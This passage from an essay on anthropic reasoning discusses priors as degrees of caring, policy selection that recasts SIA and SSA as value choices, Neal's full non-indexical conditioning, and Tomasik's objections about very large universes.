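A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but Dai points out that any particular prior contains information, such as the choice of universal machine. Saying that evolution gave us a good prior helps only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then we have to ask what prior evolution started from. Dai leans toward the last interpretation because people may be allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this could just move the problem into ethics.

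On this view, an agent doesn't have to work out which world it is in. It chooses one policy for all worlds, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and picks the policy with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_w c(w)\, U(w, \pi)$$

where c(w) is how much the agent cares about world w, and U(w, π) is how good that world is if every copy of the agent follows policy π. In the formalism that Kosoy proposed in 2014, the agent also chooses a policy for all worlds at once, with weights from a prior based on program length.

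Suppose there are two worlds. World A contains one copy of the agent, in a room with a button. World B contains ten copies in ten identical rooms. Pressing the button in A gives 6 units of benefit to someone outside. Each press in B takes 1 unit from a different person. The copies can't tell the rooms apart, so they all press or none of them do. The table shows the value of pressing compared with not pressing.

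| Weight of A | Weight of B | If we add up the effects on everyone | If we average over the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | +0.67 | +3.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −2.00 | +2.50 |
| 1/9 | 8/9 | −8.22 | −0.22 |

The agent never has to assign a probability to being in A. Adding up the effects leads to the same choices as SIA, and averaging them leads to the same choices as SSA, so the dispute between those rules becomes a dispute about values. If the agent adds up the effects, however, the looped worlds with $2^{2^n}$ observers can make the sum for V(π) grow without limit, as the weights did under SIA, unless there is a limit on how good or bad a world can be.

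The choice also still depends on the weights. An agent that adds up the effects presses the button in the first row but not in the second. The ratio of the weights differs between those rows by a factor of two, which corresponds to one bit of description length. Changing the description language could easily shift the lengths by that much.

### Caring only about pleasant worlds

A commenter on Dai's post asks why anyone should then care most about simple worlds. We could adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that puts all its weight on worlds where everything goes as we want. An action prescribed for a certain observation affects only worlds in which someone makes that observation, so the other worlds drop out much as they do in Bayesian updating. But evidence wouldn't stop us from adopting this prior, because infinitely many worlds match everything we have seen so far and become pleasant tomorrow.

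The reply in the discussion is that most people don't have such preferences. If someone convinced us that all possible worlds were real, we probably wouldn't put all our money into lottery tickets, which suggests that we already care more about simple worlds. This describes people's behavior fairly, but they may behave this way because they believe that simple worlds are more likely, and the concern interpretation was supposed to replace that belief.

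It also has a moral drawback. If a world takes 10 more bits to describe than ours, its inhabitants count about a thousandth as much as we do. Carlsmith objected to caring less about people in rooms with long numbers, and the same objection could apply to caring less about people in worlds with long laws.

### Updating on everything except one's place

The remaining approach keeps a prior over worlds as a set of beliefs but doesn't specify where in a world the observer is. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) proposes that we update on the fact that someone with exactly our memories exists. This multiplies each world's weight by the probability that it contains at least one such person. The rule needs no reference class, and two people who share all their evidence about the world will always agree.

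In one of Neal's examples, an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely. Each person sits alone in a room and tosses a coin three times. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that someone got this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject falls from 5 percent to 0.93 percent, and the probability that there are 20 rises from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. Neal thinks this update is wrong, because you were bound to get some sequence and it shouldn't matter which.

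The error comes from leaving out evidence. The full evidence is that someone who got that sequence also has your hair color, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject is so unlikely to match all this that the probability that someone does is almost proportional to the number of subjects. The probability that there are n subjects therefore becomes n/210 whatever the coins showed, which is the same result that SIA gives.

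Suppose each observer in a world has a $10^{-30}$ chance of having your memories, though the true chance would be far smaller. Suppose also that world B always has 1,000 times as many observers as world A.

| Observers in A | Observers in B | Chance that A contains your memories | Chance that B does | Factor in favor of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 |
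| $10^{27}$ | $10^{30}$ | 0.001 | 0.63 | 632 |
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{33}$ | 0.63 | Practically 1 | 1.58 |
| $10^{33}$ | $10^{36}$ | Practically 1 | Practically 1 | 1 |

Small worlds gain weight in proportion to their population, as they do under SIA. Once a world almost certainly contains your memories, more observers make no difference to its weight. A probability can't exceed 1, so the weights always have a finite sum, whereas under SIA the sum can be infinite.

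However, the rule can make beliefs shift in a predictable direction, as *Anthropics* points out. Suppose a world is equally likely to contain one copy of you or ten identical copies. Someone with your memories exists either way, so you start at even odds. Then every copy tosses a coin ten times. The sequence you see is almost ten times as likely to occur if there are ten copies as if there is one, so you now favor the ten-copy world by nearly ten to one. Any other sequence would have had the same effect. You could have predicted this shift before the first toss, but under the rule your odds were still even then.

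Neal could answer that this case requires several people with exactly the same memories. When he discusses the presumptuous philosopher and observers produced by chance, he considers only universes too small for such duplicates to be likely, and he warns against pushing thought experiments to extremes. That restriction is reasonable for puzzles, but a prior over all physical worlds must also cover enormous ones. Neal discusses infinite universes separately, in connection with inflationary cosmology.

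### When every experience occurs somewhere

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik objects that Neal's rule itself favors very large universes, since a larger universe is more likely to contain us. In a large enough universe, someone has our exact memories whatever the laws are, if only because a fluctuation produced them. Every theory that posits such a universe therefore gives probability 1 to someone having those memories, so no experiment can change the theories' relative probabilities from their prior values.

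A simplicity prior makes this worse. The short program that runs all programs produces every computable observer, including observers with our memories. In Hutter's scheme, it gets less weight than ordinary physics because the observer's address must also specify our universe. Neal's rule doesn't penalize the length of an address, so if this program takes 1,000 bits and the laws of our universe take 16,000, the program gets at least $2^{15{,}000}$ times as much weight as our universe alone. For every possible next observation, it contains observers with our memories who make that observation, so it can't be used to predict what we will see.

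Tomasik adds a principle of indifference, under which we are equally likely to be any of the observers we can't distinguish from ourselves. Suppose one multiverse contains universes with two different values of some physical constant, and our experiment shows the first value. A few observers get that result by accident, but almost everyone who gets it lives where the constant has that value, so we probably do too. But if two theories describe different multiverses and both certainly contain us, the principle doesn't help us choose between them. In an infinite multiverse, "equally likely" also requires a measure.

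He suggests that we might still act as if the multiverse is very large, because our choices would then have more effect through all our copies. In a later addition, he calls most of his earlier reasoning partly confused. He now thinks of himself as all his copies at once and relies on ordinary prior probabilities to decide between theories.
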